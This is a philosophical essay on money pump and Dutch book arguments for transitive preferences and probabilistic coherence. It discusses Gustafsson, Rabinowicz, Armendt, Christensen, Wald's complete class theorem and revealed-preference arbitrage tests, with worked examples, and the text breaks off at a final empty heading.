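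In 2001, Rabinowicz described a sequence with the same shape as the simpler tree, in which an agent with cyclic preferences passes up a free bonus. He thought that actually taking the agent's money would need a more complicated tree. The Upfront Money Pump replaces the missed bonus with a payment. It also works for longer cycles, because the dean can keep adding offers until he has gone through every option.

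The payment can even be enormous. Suppose Mr. S would always give up one more cent for the contract he prefers, however much he has already lost. The dean can extend the sequence backwards, raising the price a cent at a time, until Mr. S prefers to pay more than a million dollars at the start. A man choosing between salaries of $5,000 and $6,000 is unlikely to have such preferences, but the $20 payment is enough for the argument.

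### Attempts to keep the cycle

Mr. S seems to do nothing wrong at node 1. If he will take B unless he pays, and he would rather pay, then paying is sensible. Some philosophers conclude that he could not really have kept A, because nothing he does at node 1 can make his later self refuse two offers that he will want to accept. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the preferences, but says he is criticizing the preferences themselves. Only their cyclic structure prevents Mr. S from keeping the contract. If his preferences were not cyclic, he could refuse every offer he did not like and still have A at the end. This reply assumes that Mr. S will act on his preferences at each node, but defenders of resolute choice deny that he must.

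Another defence is a rule that Gustafsson calls self-regulation. Under this rule, Mr. S avoids, if he can, any step from which rational choices could lead to an outcome he would not have picked from the full list. He would not pick A⁻ from a list of A, A⁻, B and C, so he refuses to pay at node 1. Gustafsson's main answer is that the proof by contradiction still applies to Mr. S. The proof shows that refusing is irrational on very modest assumptions, and adopting a rule does not make those assumptions false.

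He also constructs a pump for agents who follow the rule. Suppose Mr. S starts with a draw that gives him a one-third chance of each of the three contracts. The dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If Mr. S declines, the dean will wait for the draw and then, for $40, sell him whichever contract he prefers to the one he has drawn. Assume he would buy at that price. Declining then gives him equal chances of the same three contracts, minus $40, so he does better to pay $20 now. Self-regulation can't help, since he can expect to get only these two prospects and would not have picked either over the free draw.

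He might instead say that A⁻ is worse when he could have had A for free, and so count it as a different outcome. That defence depends on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes.

Dougherty's own money pump does not use backward induction. His customer, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. Mr Whippee offers to swap a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting each offer gives her a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. She therefore accepts all three, and again has a pint of each, but less money.

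This argument is appealingly simple, but it covers fewer cases. It works only if Jones's ranking of the flavours does not depend on how many pints she has and her choices do not influence one another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that stable preferences would guarantee that her choices are independent, because one choice may affect how rational she is when she makes the next. The argument also does not apply to Mr. S, who can hold only one post at a time.

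### From cycles to transitivity

Transitivity also rules out the preferences of the coffee drinker, who is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump but prefers three lumps to one. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on him. Suppose he starts with three lumps, and the waiter offers first to let him keep them for a small charge, then to swap them for one lump, then for two. He knows that if he refuses the single lump he will end up with two or three, neither of which he likes less than one. So he refuses it and has no reason to pay at the start.

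Davidson and colleagues argued against preferences like the coffee drinker's. They said that someone who regards neighbouring options in a series as equivalent will trade the first for the last, one swap at a time, although he believes the first is better. The coffee drinker might swap three lumps for two and then two for one. But he could just as rationally refuse to swap options he regards as equivalent, so his preferences don't force him to end up with the worse cup.

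Gustafsson uses small charges to turn the indifference into strict preference. Suppose the drinker would pay two cents to have three lumps instead of one. He cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, so he prefers one lump for free to two lumps for a cent. For the same reason, he prefers two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. He now has a cycle:

three lumps for two cents ≻ one lump for free ≻ two lumps for one cent ≻ three lumps for two cents.

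The Upfront Money Pump works on this cycle as on any other. It also works on an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A, and in that case a single souring is enough. For an agent with a preferential gap somewhere in the chain, Gustafsson relies instead on a separate argument for completeness.

The derivation assumes that when someone is indifferent between two options, making one slightly worse makes them prefer the other. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity, and a critic might reject it for the same reasons they reject transitivity. Suppose someone says she is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar, although she would rather not pay the dollar. Calling this irrational would assume what the argument is supposed to prove. Gustafsson's better reply is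 that what she calls indifference behaves exactly like a preferential gap, so an argument against gaps would apply to her too.

His other method comes from an example by George Schumm, which Rabinowicz describes. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each contain a red ball, a blue ball and a green ball. A shopper prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 3, the blue ball in box 2 to the one in box 1, and the green ball in box 3 to the one in box 2. He cannot tell any other two balls of the same colour apart. If he prefers a box that is better in one colour and no different in the others, he prefers box 1 to box 3, box 3 to box 2, and box 2 to box 1. This cycle of strict preferences arises only because his indifference between similar shades is intransitive for all three colours.

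The coffee drinker's intransitive preferences concern only one dimension. Gustafsson adds the others by using gambles instead of boxes. The three gambles depend on whether a wheel stops on red, blue or green.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

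On red, gamble 1 gives three lumps and gamble 2 gives one, so the drinker prefers gamble 1. On blue and green, the cups differ by one lump, and he is indifferent. It seems he should prefer gamble 1 overall, since it is better on one colour and no worse on the others. By the same reasoning, he should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, because of green, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, because of blue. The dean can therefore sell him gambles instead of contracts.

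This method doesn't assume that small charges break indifference, so the traveller who cannot choose between Austin and Boston has no special reason to reject it. It does require the dominance principle that one should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. Gustafsson concedes that this principle may presuppose part of independence, an axiom he wants to defend later, and he answers the usual counterexamples to it separately.

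In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) responds to an earlier version of the method, which Gustafsson published in 2010. He accepts the dominance principle but questions whether it always applies. His milder objection is that the agent sets the probabilities. Each comparison in the table depends on a single colour, so if the drinker is certain that the wheel will never stop on red, whatever the waiter tells him, he is indifferent between gambles 1 and 2 and his preferences don't form a cycle.

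Mongin's main objection is that preferences may depend on the event. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, who does not know what shape he will be in next year. If his shape is excellent, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if it is mediocre, they will be equally horrible. He will care which one he does only if his shape is fair, in which case he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa. If the three gambles assign mountains according to his shape, he has a strict preference in only one of the comparisons between them, and there is no cycle.

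The natural reply is to use a coloured wheel instead, but Mongin answers that the climber would still be uncertain about his shape. There are now nine possible combinations of colour and shape, and "red" covers three of them, in which the climber has different preferences. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

His own example seems weaker than he suggests. We can apply the dominance principle directly to the nine combinations of colour and shape. Suppose the wheel decides which mountain the climber gets, following the table but with Mont Blanc replacing three lumps, Monte Rosa two and Gran Paradiso one. If the climber's shape is excellent or mediocre, he is indifferent between all the gambles whatever the colour. If his shape is fair, he has the coffee drinker's preferences. Gamble 1 is therefore better than gamble 2 when the wheel stops on red and his shape is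 fair, and no worse in the other eight combinations. The other two comparisons work in the same way, so his preferences form a cycle as long as he thinks the wheel could stop on each of the colours in a year when his shape is fair.

The objection is stronger if the climber's preferences would reverse when he was in excellent shape, so that he would then rather climb Gran Paradiso. Gamble 1 would be better than gamble 2 in one combination and worse in another, so the dominance principle would not rank them. To exploit him, Gustafsson would have to return to small charges and assume that they break indifference.

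## What exploitability shows: inconsistency, imprudence or only a hazard

Suppose that the Upfront Money Pump works, and Mr. S knowingly pays $20 for a contract he already has. Even philosophers who accept this disagree about what it shows. Some think that paying is itself the fault, and that any preferences that would make him pay are therefore faulty too. Others think the payment is a symptom of an underlying fault, which is that he values one thing in two different ways. Still others think that his preferences are merely hazardous, and that risking a loss of money need not be irrational.

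### A loss that may never happen

The simplest complaint about cyclic preferences, that they are imprudent because they cost money, is weak as practical advice. Few people will ever meet an exploiter who knows their preferences and has the right sequence of offers ready, and an eccentric billionaire could just as well pay people to have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson says his argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do any harm.

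He relies instead on his argument's fifth premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, on which preferences that would force a violation of rationality in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. A loss need not involve such a violation. If the dean fined everyone with transitive preferences, they would lose money, but they would not be paying for something they could have kept for free, so the principle would not count against their preferences.

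Gustafsson accepts it on the ground that rationality should not depend on luck. But rationality also would not depend on luck if cyclic preferences were never irrational and Mr. S was merely unlucky to meet the dean. A habit of believing strangers would ruin someone who lived among swindlers, yet we don't call it foolish in a village where nobody lies. Perhaps preferences, like habits, only have to suit the situations people actually face.

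A defender of the principle can answer that preferences are more like beliefs than habits, and that contradictory beliefs are defective even if nobody ever asks about them. This is a good answer if cyclic preferences resemble contradictory beliefs, but someone who doubts that cyclic preferences are irrational will probably doubt the resemblance too.

The principle also assumes that rational preferences never lead to a dilemma in which every option violates some requirement. If such dilemmas exist, the situation could force an agent into a violation, and we could not infer from that that anything was wrong with the agent's preferences.

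### One bet at two prices

The comparison with contradictory beliefs goes back to Frank Ramsey. In 1926 he argued that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were described, which he called absurd. He added only afterwards that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person, meaning a set of bets that together leave the person with a loss whatever happens.

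Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, follows Brian Skyrms in treating the sure loss as a dramatic illustration of an existing fault. Suppose a football fan thinks that France and Brazil each have a 30 per cent chance of winning a tournament, but that the chance of one or the other winning is only 50 per cent. A ticket that pays $1 if France wins is worth 30 cents to her, and so is a similar ticket on Brazil, so she seems to value the pair at 60 cents. But a single ticket that pays $1 if either team wins is worth only 50 cents to her, although it pays exactly what the pair pays. A bookmaker can sell her the pair for 60 cents, buy the single ticket from her for 50, and keep the difference.

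Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing, at the same time, two different evaluations that guide choice. On this view, it doesn't matter that the bookmaker is imaginary. Armendt does not derive the norm against a divided mind from the fan's interest in keeping her money, and he finds it hard to think of anything more fundamental to derive it from. He also doesn't think the fault must be serious. Someone offered a large enough reward for being inconsistent might do well to accept it.

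Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, thinks that even this ties the fault too closely to choice. Ramsey could describe incoherent beliefs as inconsistent preferences because he defined degrees of belief by the bets a person prefers. But Christensen imagines people who have beliefs and no preferences. If one of them thought "France will win" more likely than "France or Brazil will win", something would be wrong with her beliefs, even though she would not care about any bet.

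Christensen proposes instead that a degree of belief *sanctions* certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer is inclined to bet. If we can work out, without knowing anything about the world, that betting at a set of odds guarantees a loss, then the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that together sanction them. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a conclusive proof.

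His objection does not protect Mr. S, whose preferences are themselves in question. But to accuse Mr. S of a divided mind, we need to find something that he values in two different ways. He makes three comparisons, between A and B, B and C, and C and A, and reaches one verdict on each. Only someone who already accepts transitivity would treat his preferences for B over C and for C over A as a second comparison of A with B, which contradicts the first. Ramsey's account does not help. In a passage that Christensen quotes, Ramsey explains inconsistency as a violation of the laws of preference, and his example of such a law is that "preferability is a transitive asymmetrical relation".

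The dean's whole series of trades is a better candidate. Mr. S would refuse a single offer to pay the dean $60 and keep the contract he already had, but he accepts each of the three swaps that add up to the same exchange. His choice therefore seems to depend on the form of the offer, which Ramsey called absurd.

### Trades one at a time and all together

Schick's 1986 paper objects to this as well, on the grounds that the value of several trades together need not be the sum of their separate values. The football fan could value each ticket at 30 cents on its own and the pair at 50 cents. She would then buy one ticket for 30 cents but refuse to pay another 30 for the second, and she would value the pair the same however the bookmaker described it. Mr. S could likewise be willing to make any one of the swaps but not all three.

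Armendt illustrates the point with a traveller who has $2. The bus costs $1, but she would rather take a taxi, which costs $6. She would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and she would accept the same bet on a five. But she won't accept both, because if she lost both she would have to walk home. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent has already bet a large sum that she will buy no more bets that day. She may then refuse any further bet, however good it would otherwise be.

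Armendt replies that dollars do not measure everything the traveller has at stake. Suppose we state the payoffs in units of value, so that they include the walk home. If she still refuses the pair of bets, the natural reason is that she gives extra weight to combined losses. But then she should also give extra weight to the loss when someone doubles the stakes on a single bet, and would want better odds. The betting argument already rests on the assumption that her odds do not change with the stakes, because the strength of a belief should not depend on how much is at stake. Armendt concludes that the critic has rejected this picture of belief rather than found a gap in the argument.

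He admits this falls short of a proof. It also does not cover values that differ in the other direction, as when someone would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks.

This defence does not apply to contracts, because it depends on an assumption about belief. We have no similar reason to think that the value of a swap to Mr. S is independent of his other swaps. Schick's objection therefore seems stronger against the dean's three bribes than against the bookmaker's bets. But it does not affect the Upfront Money Pump, in which Mr. S accepts just one offer, to pay $20 and keep contract A. We can see that he has lost $20 without adding up the values of several trades.

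### Refusing to deal

A cautious agent might refuse to deal with deans or bookmakers. Isaac Levi (1988) and Patrick Maher (1992) made a similar suggestion about Dutch books in which the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. An agent who foresees that the bets will lead to a sure loss can refuse the early ones.

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, answered that this assumes the bookmaker will then go home. If he comes back tomorrow with a bet the agent will want by then, refusing today's bets does not stop her from accepting it. In Skyrms's words, "Seeing it coming does not help." Mr. S is in the same position in the Upfront Money Pump. If he refuses to pay, the dean will offer him B, and he will want it.

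Mr. S could refuse every offer only by acting against his preferences at a later node, as a resolute agent might. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2001 that someone can be immune to money pumps without satisfying the usual conditions on preference, and a resolute agent with cyclic preferences seems to be a clear example. If so, Mr. S is exploitable because of his preferences combined with the way he chooses, and a critic has to explain why the preferences are to blame. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S's way of choosing is correct, since by Decision-Tree Separability only what he can still reach should matter to him.

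### Expecting to change one's mind

Rabinowicz, who designed one of the money pumps that work against agents with foresight, denies that these pumps prove cyclic preferences irrational. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. If someone has good reasons for cyclic preferences, the fact that they could cost him money may not be enough to condemn them. Rabinowicz supports this by comparing such a person with people who expect their beliefs to change for the worse.

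The comparison concerns the Principle of Reflection, which says that someone's present beliefs should defer to her future ones. Let P be her present probabilities and P′ her probabilities at some later time. For any statement H, Reflection requires that

P(H, given that P′(H) = k) = k,

whenever she thinks that P′(H) = k is possible. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates this principle. Yet someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting H has good reason to violate it.

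Rabinowicz works through the bets in an abstract case, which we can make concrete. Nora is about to take a medicine that makes one patient in five gloomy. If it makes her gloomy, she will think there is only a ½ chance that her sister will visit on Sunday, although she will have learned nothing new about her sister. Nora now thinks the chance of a visit is ¾ even if the medicine makes her gloomy, so she violates Reflection.

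Today, a bookmaker offers Nora two bets. One costs $1 and pays $5 if the medicine makes her gloomy. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if her sister visits, with a full refund if the medicine has no effect. If Nora becomes gloomy, he will offer her a third bet tomorrow, in which he gives her $10 up front and she pays him $20 if her sister visits. Each bet is fair by the probabilities she has when he offers it.

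| | First bet | Second and third bets together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine has no effect | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |
| The medicine makes her gloomy | +$4 | −$5 | −$1 |

If she is gloomy, the $20 payments for a visit cancel out, and she has bought for $15 what she sells for $10.

Refusing today's bets will not protect her, because the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's bet anyway. By her present beliefs, accepting that bet would cost her $5 on average if she became gloomy. She has a one-in-five chance of becoming gloomy, so she faces an expected loss of $1 before she accepts any bet. Today's two bets replace this with a certain loss of $1. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each of them, she does slightly better by accepting, and so she knowingly makes all the bets needed for a sure loss.

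Nora does not seem to have done anything wrong. To satisfy Reflection, she would have to treat the effects of a medicine as evidence about her sister's plans. Christensen also thinks common sense often requires people to distrust the beliefs they expect to have. The bets that exploit Nora are fair by her beliefs on two different days, and those beliefs need not be consistent with each other in the way her beliefs on one day should be. She is therefore not inconsistent at any single time, though anyone who counts every exploitable attitude as irrational must still condemn her.

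Rabinowicz sees that Mr. S, unlike Nora, expects his preferences to stay the same, and responds by comparing a person at different times to the members of a family. Suppose a couple own a saloon car. The wife prefers a van to the saloon and the saloon to a jeep, while the husband prefers the jeep to the van. If each can trade the car without the other's consent, a dealer can charge the wife to swap the saloon for the van, the husband to swap the van for the jeep, and the wife again to swap the jeep for the saloon. The couple have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice. They would do better to coordinate, but Rabinowicz does not think that rationality requires either of them to do so. He thinks the same about one person's choices at different times.

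In a later paper, Rabinowicz suggests that in both Dutch books and money pumps, the agent decides on each offer separately and never on the whole package.

These examples show that a sure loss doesn't prove anyone irrational, but they are less useful for defending Mr. S. The couple lose money because two people with reasonable preferences disagree, and Nora loses it because she disagrees with a later self whom she has reason to distrust. Mr. S has the same preferences at every node and sees nothing wrong with them. Gustafsson's argument concerns an agent whose preferences stay fixed, so it can count against Mr. S without counting against Nora or the couple.

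Rabinowicz can still say that Mr. S has good grounds for his preferences, since he has a respectable reason for each. But good grounds for each preference may not be good grounds for having all three, just as good evidence for each of three statements does not show that they can all be true.

### Worse by whose standard?

The $20 counts as a loss only if Mr. S has a standard by which A⁻ is worse than A. He does prefer A to A⁻, but he also prefers C to A, B to C, and A⁻ to B, so he could describe the move from A to A⁻ as three successive improvements. Why should he judge the move by the one preference on which he is worse off, rather than by the three on which he seems to be better off?

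The best reply is that the three improvements add up to an overall improvement only if transitivity holds. If Mr. S rejects transitivity, he cannot use it to argue that A⁻ is better than A. He is left with the direct comparison, in which A is better.

A critic of the money pump might answer that Mr. S also prefers C to A, so by the same reasoning he would be worse off with A than with C. Whichever contract he holds, he could have had one he prefers. If it were irrational to end up with something one likes less than an available alternative, his preferences would be irrational even if he never traded, and the money pump would be unnecessary. But anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will reject that premise.

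The argument therefore has to show that A⁻ is a worse choice than any of the three contracts, even for someone with a cycle. Gustafsson's Uncovered-Choice Rule gives a way to do this. It rules out an option X if some available option is preferred to X and also to everything that X is preferred to. Mr. S prefers A to A⁻, and he also prefers A to B, the only option he likes less than A⁻, so the rule excludes A⁻. Although he prefers A to B, the rule does not exclude B, because he prefers B to C but does not prefer A to C.

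Mr. S could also break his cycle at any of its three points and still prefer A to A⁻. Although his preferences don't determine which contract he should want, they do imply that he should not want to pay for one he could have for free.

### Offers without end

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to exploit people with ordinary preferences. Suppose Ruth, whose preferences satisfy all four axioms, starts with her mug. A trader offers her a dollar to continue, then another, and so on without end. (The offers could come faster and faster, so that infinitely many fit into an hour.) She can stop whenever she likes and keep the mug and all the money she has received. But if she never stops, she must return all of it and pay a dollar more.

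At every point, accepting one more dollar and then stopping is better than stopping now. If Ruth always accepts for this reason, she ends up a dollar poorer with a mug she could have kept for free. If exploitability shows that preferences are irrational, then preferring more money to less seems irrational too.

Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require Ruth to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee at the start that accepting the first dollar would lead her to accept all the rest and lose a dollar. She would prefer to refuse and keep the mug, so accepting the first dollar would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition that rationality requires it.

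He also argues that rationality does not permit Ruth to accept every offer. Here he uses a more cautious form of backward induction, which forbids an option if rationally permitted choices could lead from it to an outcome worse than every outcome that such choices could lead to from the alternative. If Ruth could rationally accept every offer, accepting the first could leave her with the mug and a dollar less, whereas refusing it would certainly leave her with the mug. The rule would then forbid her to accept the first offer.

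This does not settle where Ruth should stop. She cannot take the first opportunity to end every such series, because the trader could begin by offering to leave her alone for 50 cents, and she would then pay for her mug at once. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should ignore any reason for a plan that she would no longer find convincing when the time came to act on it. If she planned to stop at $1,000, she would have the same reason to take another dollar when she got there as she had before, and no special reason to stop. If she always continued, she would end up with a loss. He concludes that she should refuse to pay the 50 cents and then walk away with just the mug.

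This advice is odd because Ruth could have had $1,000, and a resolute agent who planned to stop there would have got it. Gustafsson accepts that Ruth must pass up a sure gain whatever she does, since she could have had more wherever she stops. He therefore distinguishes passing up a gain from paying for something one could have kept for free. If both were irrational, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability would imply that it is irrational to prefer more money to less.

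A lot depends on the distinction, because a dollar that Ruth fails to collect leaves her just as far short of what she could have had as a dollar she pays. A further difference between her and Mr. S makes the distinction easier to accept. Neither has a best option, but Ruth lacks one only because the offers never end. If the trader stopped after a million offers, she could collect a million dollars, whereas Mr. S has no best option even with only three contracts to choose from.

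## Theorems that start from avoiding loss

Gustafsson defends the axioms one at a time, then uses a representation theorem to get the utility function. A more direct approach would start with an agent who never accepts a sure loss and derive probabilities or utilities from that alone. Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities in roughly this way, Abraham Wald derived them for an agent who already has utilities, and economists have derived utilities for shoppers from whom nobody can make a certain profit. In each case, the question is how much of expected utility theory the assumptions already contain.

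### Prices and probabilities

De Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, concerns someone who names prices for betting tickets. A ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and she will buy or sell any number of tickets at her price. The laws of probability require that no price is negative and that a ticket on an event that is sure to happen costs $1. They also require that, if two events cannot both happen, a ticket on "one or the other" costs as much as the two separate tickets together. The theorem says that some finite set of trades at her prices will lose her money whatever happens if and only if those prices break at least one of these laws.

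The football fan's prices of 30, 30 and 50 cents broke the addition law. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a similar argument for conditional probability. Suppose a woman prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents and a ticket on "rain and a cancelled match" at 20 cents. She also pays 70 cents for a conditional ticket, which is refunded in full if it does not rain and otherwise pays $1 if the match is cancelled. The multiplication law requires the ticket on both events to cost 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents. A trader sells her ten tickets on rain and ten conditional tickets, and buys ten tickets on both events from her.

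| | Tickets on rain | Conditional tickets | Tickets on both | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match played | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

Yudkowsky leaves the general proof to the reader, but it is short. Let q be the price of the ticket on rain, r the price of the conditional ticket and b the price of the ticket on both. For each conditional ticket the trader sells, he also sells r tickets on rain and buys one ticket on both. He gains qr − b in all three rows, which is 22 cents at these prices. If b is greater than qr, he profits by making the opposite trades, so she is safe from him only if b = qr.

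To see why the converse holds, suppose she raises the price of the ticket on both to 42 cents. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.18 and 0.42 for the three rows, each ticket pays on average exactly what it costs, so any combination of trades has an average gain of zero. A combination that lost her money in every row would have a negative average gain, so no such combination exists.

However, obeying the laws of probability does not protect her from every dominated strategy. If she is certain that it will not rain, she will give away tickets that pay out if it rains. She then loses money if it rains and gains nothing if it does not. To avoid this, she must give every real possibility a probability above zero.

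Yudkowsky admits that nobody should in practice buy and sell bets at the same price, since people who know more would take advantage. He treats the story as shorthand for one in which the agent only prefers more apples to fewer. In that version, someone who gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7 would swap an apple for a gamble that pays 0.8 of an apple either way, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. This still assumes that she values a gamble by multiplying each payoff by its weight and adding the results. Neither version restricts what she wants, so Mr. S could price every bet by the laws of probability and keep his circular preferences over contracts.

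### Undominated rules

Yudkowsky cites Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that an agent must use such weights at all, but he says he cannot reduce the theorem to a simple demonstration. A small example with only two possible states of the world comes close to one.

A mountaineer looks at her barometer before deciding whether to climb. It reads high on 80 per cent of fine days and 20 per cent of stormy ones. She loses 10 units of utility if she climbs in a storm, 5 if she stays at home on a fine day, and nothing otherwise. She can follow one of four simple rules or choose among them at random.

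| Rule | Expected loss if fine | Expected loss if stormy |
|---|---|---|
| Always climb | 0 | 10 |
| Always stay at home | 5 | 0 |
| Climb if the barometer reads high | 1 | 2 |
| Climb if the barometer reads low | 4 | 8 |

Climbing only when the barometer reads low is a dominated strategy, because climbing only when it reads high is better in both kinds of weather. The other three rules are undominated, and each is best for some probability of fine weather. Always climbing is best when that probability is above 8/9, always staying at home is best when it is below 1/3, and following the barometer is best in between.

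We can see why this happens in general by plotting each rule as a point, with its loss in fine weather on one axis and its loss in a storm on the other. Choosing at random between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the available points form a shape without dents. If a rule is undominated, no available point is at least as low on both axes and lower on one. We can therefore place a ruler against the shape at that point with no part of the shape on the side with lower losses. The slope of the ruler gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaling them to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

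Let r(θ, δ) be the expected loss of rule δ in state θ. A rule is called Bayes for a prior probability distribution π if no available rule has a smaller value of

Σ π(θ)·r(θ, δ).

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state that when there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every undominated rule is Bayes for some prior, and every rule that is Bayes for a prior that gives every state positive probability is undominated.

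To use this theorem, the mountaineer needs a list of states, the chance of each barometer reading in each state, and a number for every loss. The loss numbers rank all the outcomes, so her preferences over outcomes are already complete and transitive. She also averages her losses within each state, which already uses expected utility. The theorem adds only the probabilities of the states, so it cannot show that she must have a utility function.

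It also applies to one decision problem at a time. Suppose the mountaineer cares only about her worst expected loss. She does best to roll a die, stay at home on a six, and otherwise follow the barometer. Her expected loss is then 5/3 whatever the weather, and this rule is Bayes if the probability of fine weather is 1/3. She must also choose a rule for a second party on the same mountain. That party loses only 2 units if it misses a fine day. By the same reasoning, she has it follow the barometer with probability 5/9 and otherwise stay at home, and this rule is Bayes only if the probability of fine weather is 5/9.

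Each rule is undominated on its own, but no single probability supports both. If the two parties' losses add up, the pair of rules is dominated. She could instead have the first party always follow the barometer and the second follow it with probability 7/18. The total expected loss would stay the same in a storm and fall by 0.4 in fine weather. Wald's theorem therefore gives one consistent set of probabilities only if we treat all her decisions as one large problem.

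The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a scientist must estimate a number that could lie anywhere on the number line, using one reading with normally distributed error, and her loss is the square of her mistake. Reporting the reading itself is undominated, but it is not Bayes for any ordinary prior. It would need a prior spread evenly over the whole line, which no probability distribution can be. Wald excluded such cases with strong technical assumptions.

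Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) avoid those assumptions in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that, if the agent can choose between rules at random, a rule is undominated exactly when it is Bayes among the ordinary rules for some prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. This restores the connection, but it is hard to think of such a prior as anyone's opinion about the world.

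Sometimes every rule is dominated. In an example from Duanmu and Roy, someone must choose a number above 0 and no greater than 1, and then loses that amount. Whatever number she chooses, she would have lost less by choosing half of it. Like Ruth with her endless offers, she cannot avoid a dominated choice, so making one cannot always be irrational.

### Money pumps in shopping records

The third result does produce a utility function, starting from what someone bought and at what prices. A shopper buys basket 1 for $10 on a day when basket 2 costs $8. On another day, she buys basket 2 for $9 when basket 1 costs $7. An arbitrageur who knows her plans can sell basket 1 to her on the first day and buy basket 2, making $2. On the second day he can sell basket 2 to her and buy basket 1, making another $2. His stock is unchanged and he is $4 richer. She could have bought the same two baskets for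 $15 instead of $19 by swapping the days.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, call this a money pump, though nobody has led the shopper through a series of trades. A set of purchases without one is cyclically monotone, which means that no other way of assigning the same baskets to the same days would have cost less in total. This is the case if and only if there is a function U such that each basket x she bought, at the prices p on that day, maximizes

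U(x) − p·x,

where p·x is the cost of the basket. Economists call such preferences quasilinear: utility is linear in money, so an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. Lanier and colleagues credit this part of the result to Brown and Calsamiglia (2007).

No such function fits the shopper. If the baskets were worth u₁ and u₂ to her, her first purchase would require u₁ − 10 ≥ u₂ − 8 and her second u₂ − 9 ≥ u₁ − 7. Adding the two inequalities gives −19 ≥ −15, which is false. Lanier and colleagues also prove that the most an arbitrageur could gain equals the smallest amount of utility the purchases could have wasted across all possible functions U. Suppose basket 1 is worth d dollars more to her than basket 2. If d is between −2 and 2, she wastes 2 − d on the first day and 2 + d on the second, for a total of $4. If d is outside that range, the total is larger.

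The proof in the other direction constructs the utilities. Castillo and Freer (2021), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, draw a network that links every pair of purchases and label each link with a difference in cost. They give each basket a utility equal to the length of a shortest path through the network. A shortest path exists only if no loop reduces the total each time one goes round it, and such a loop would be a money pump.

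The shopper with the two baskets also fails a weaker test. She bought basket 1 on the first day, when basket 2 was cheaper, and basket 2 on the second day, when basket 1 was cheaper, so no utility function that increases with the amount of goods explains both purchases. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that shopping records are consistent with ordinary utility maximization exactly when they contain no cycles of this kind. The precise condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

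But a shopper can meet Afriat's condition and still make choices that an arbitrageur can profit from. Suppose Ana has $10 for lunch one week, when fish costs $10 and soup $8, and she buys the fish. The next week she has $9, fish still costs $10, soup costs $9, and she buys the soup. An ordinary utility function explains both choices, because she prefers fish to soup and buys fish whenever she can afford it. Yet an arbitrageur would make $2 in the first week and lose only $1 in the second.

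Castillo and Freer explain how this can happen. If Ana's preferences were quasilinear, taking the same amount of money away from two options would never change which she preferred. In the first week, she preferred fish with nothing left over to soup with $2 left over. With $1 less in each case, she should prefer fish with a $1 debt to soup with $1 left over, and so also to soup with nothing left over. So in the second week she should have borrowed a dollar and bought the fish. She did not, perhaps because nobody would lend her the dollar, or because a dollar matters more to her when she has less.

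Ana would have spent $18 instead of $19 if she had bought soup first and fish second. But she would have had to save $1 from the first week, and she may care about when she eats the fish. The extra dollar she spent is much weaker evidence of irrationality than the $20 Mr. S pays for a contract he already has. The theorem connects the absence of this kind of money pump to a special type of utility function, which a perfectly consistent person may not have.

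The two tests also give different results for some people in practice. Castillo and Freer asked 65 students to choose from 20 menus of contracts for typing up tables from an 1876 Peruvian census. By their statistical criterion, 77 per cent of the students chose consistently with an ordinary utility function, and 86 per cent of those also chose consistently with a quasilinear one.

### Are there coherence theorems?

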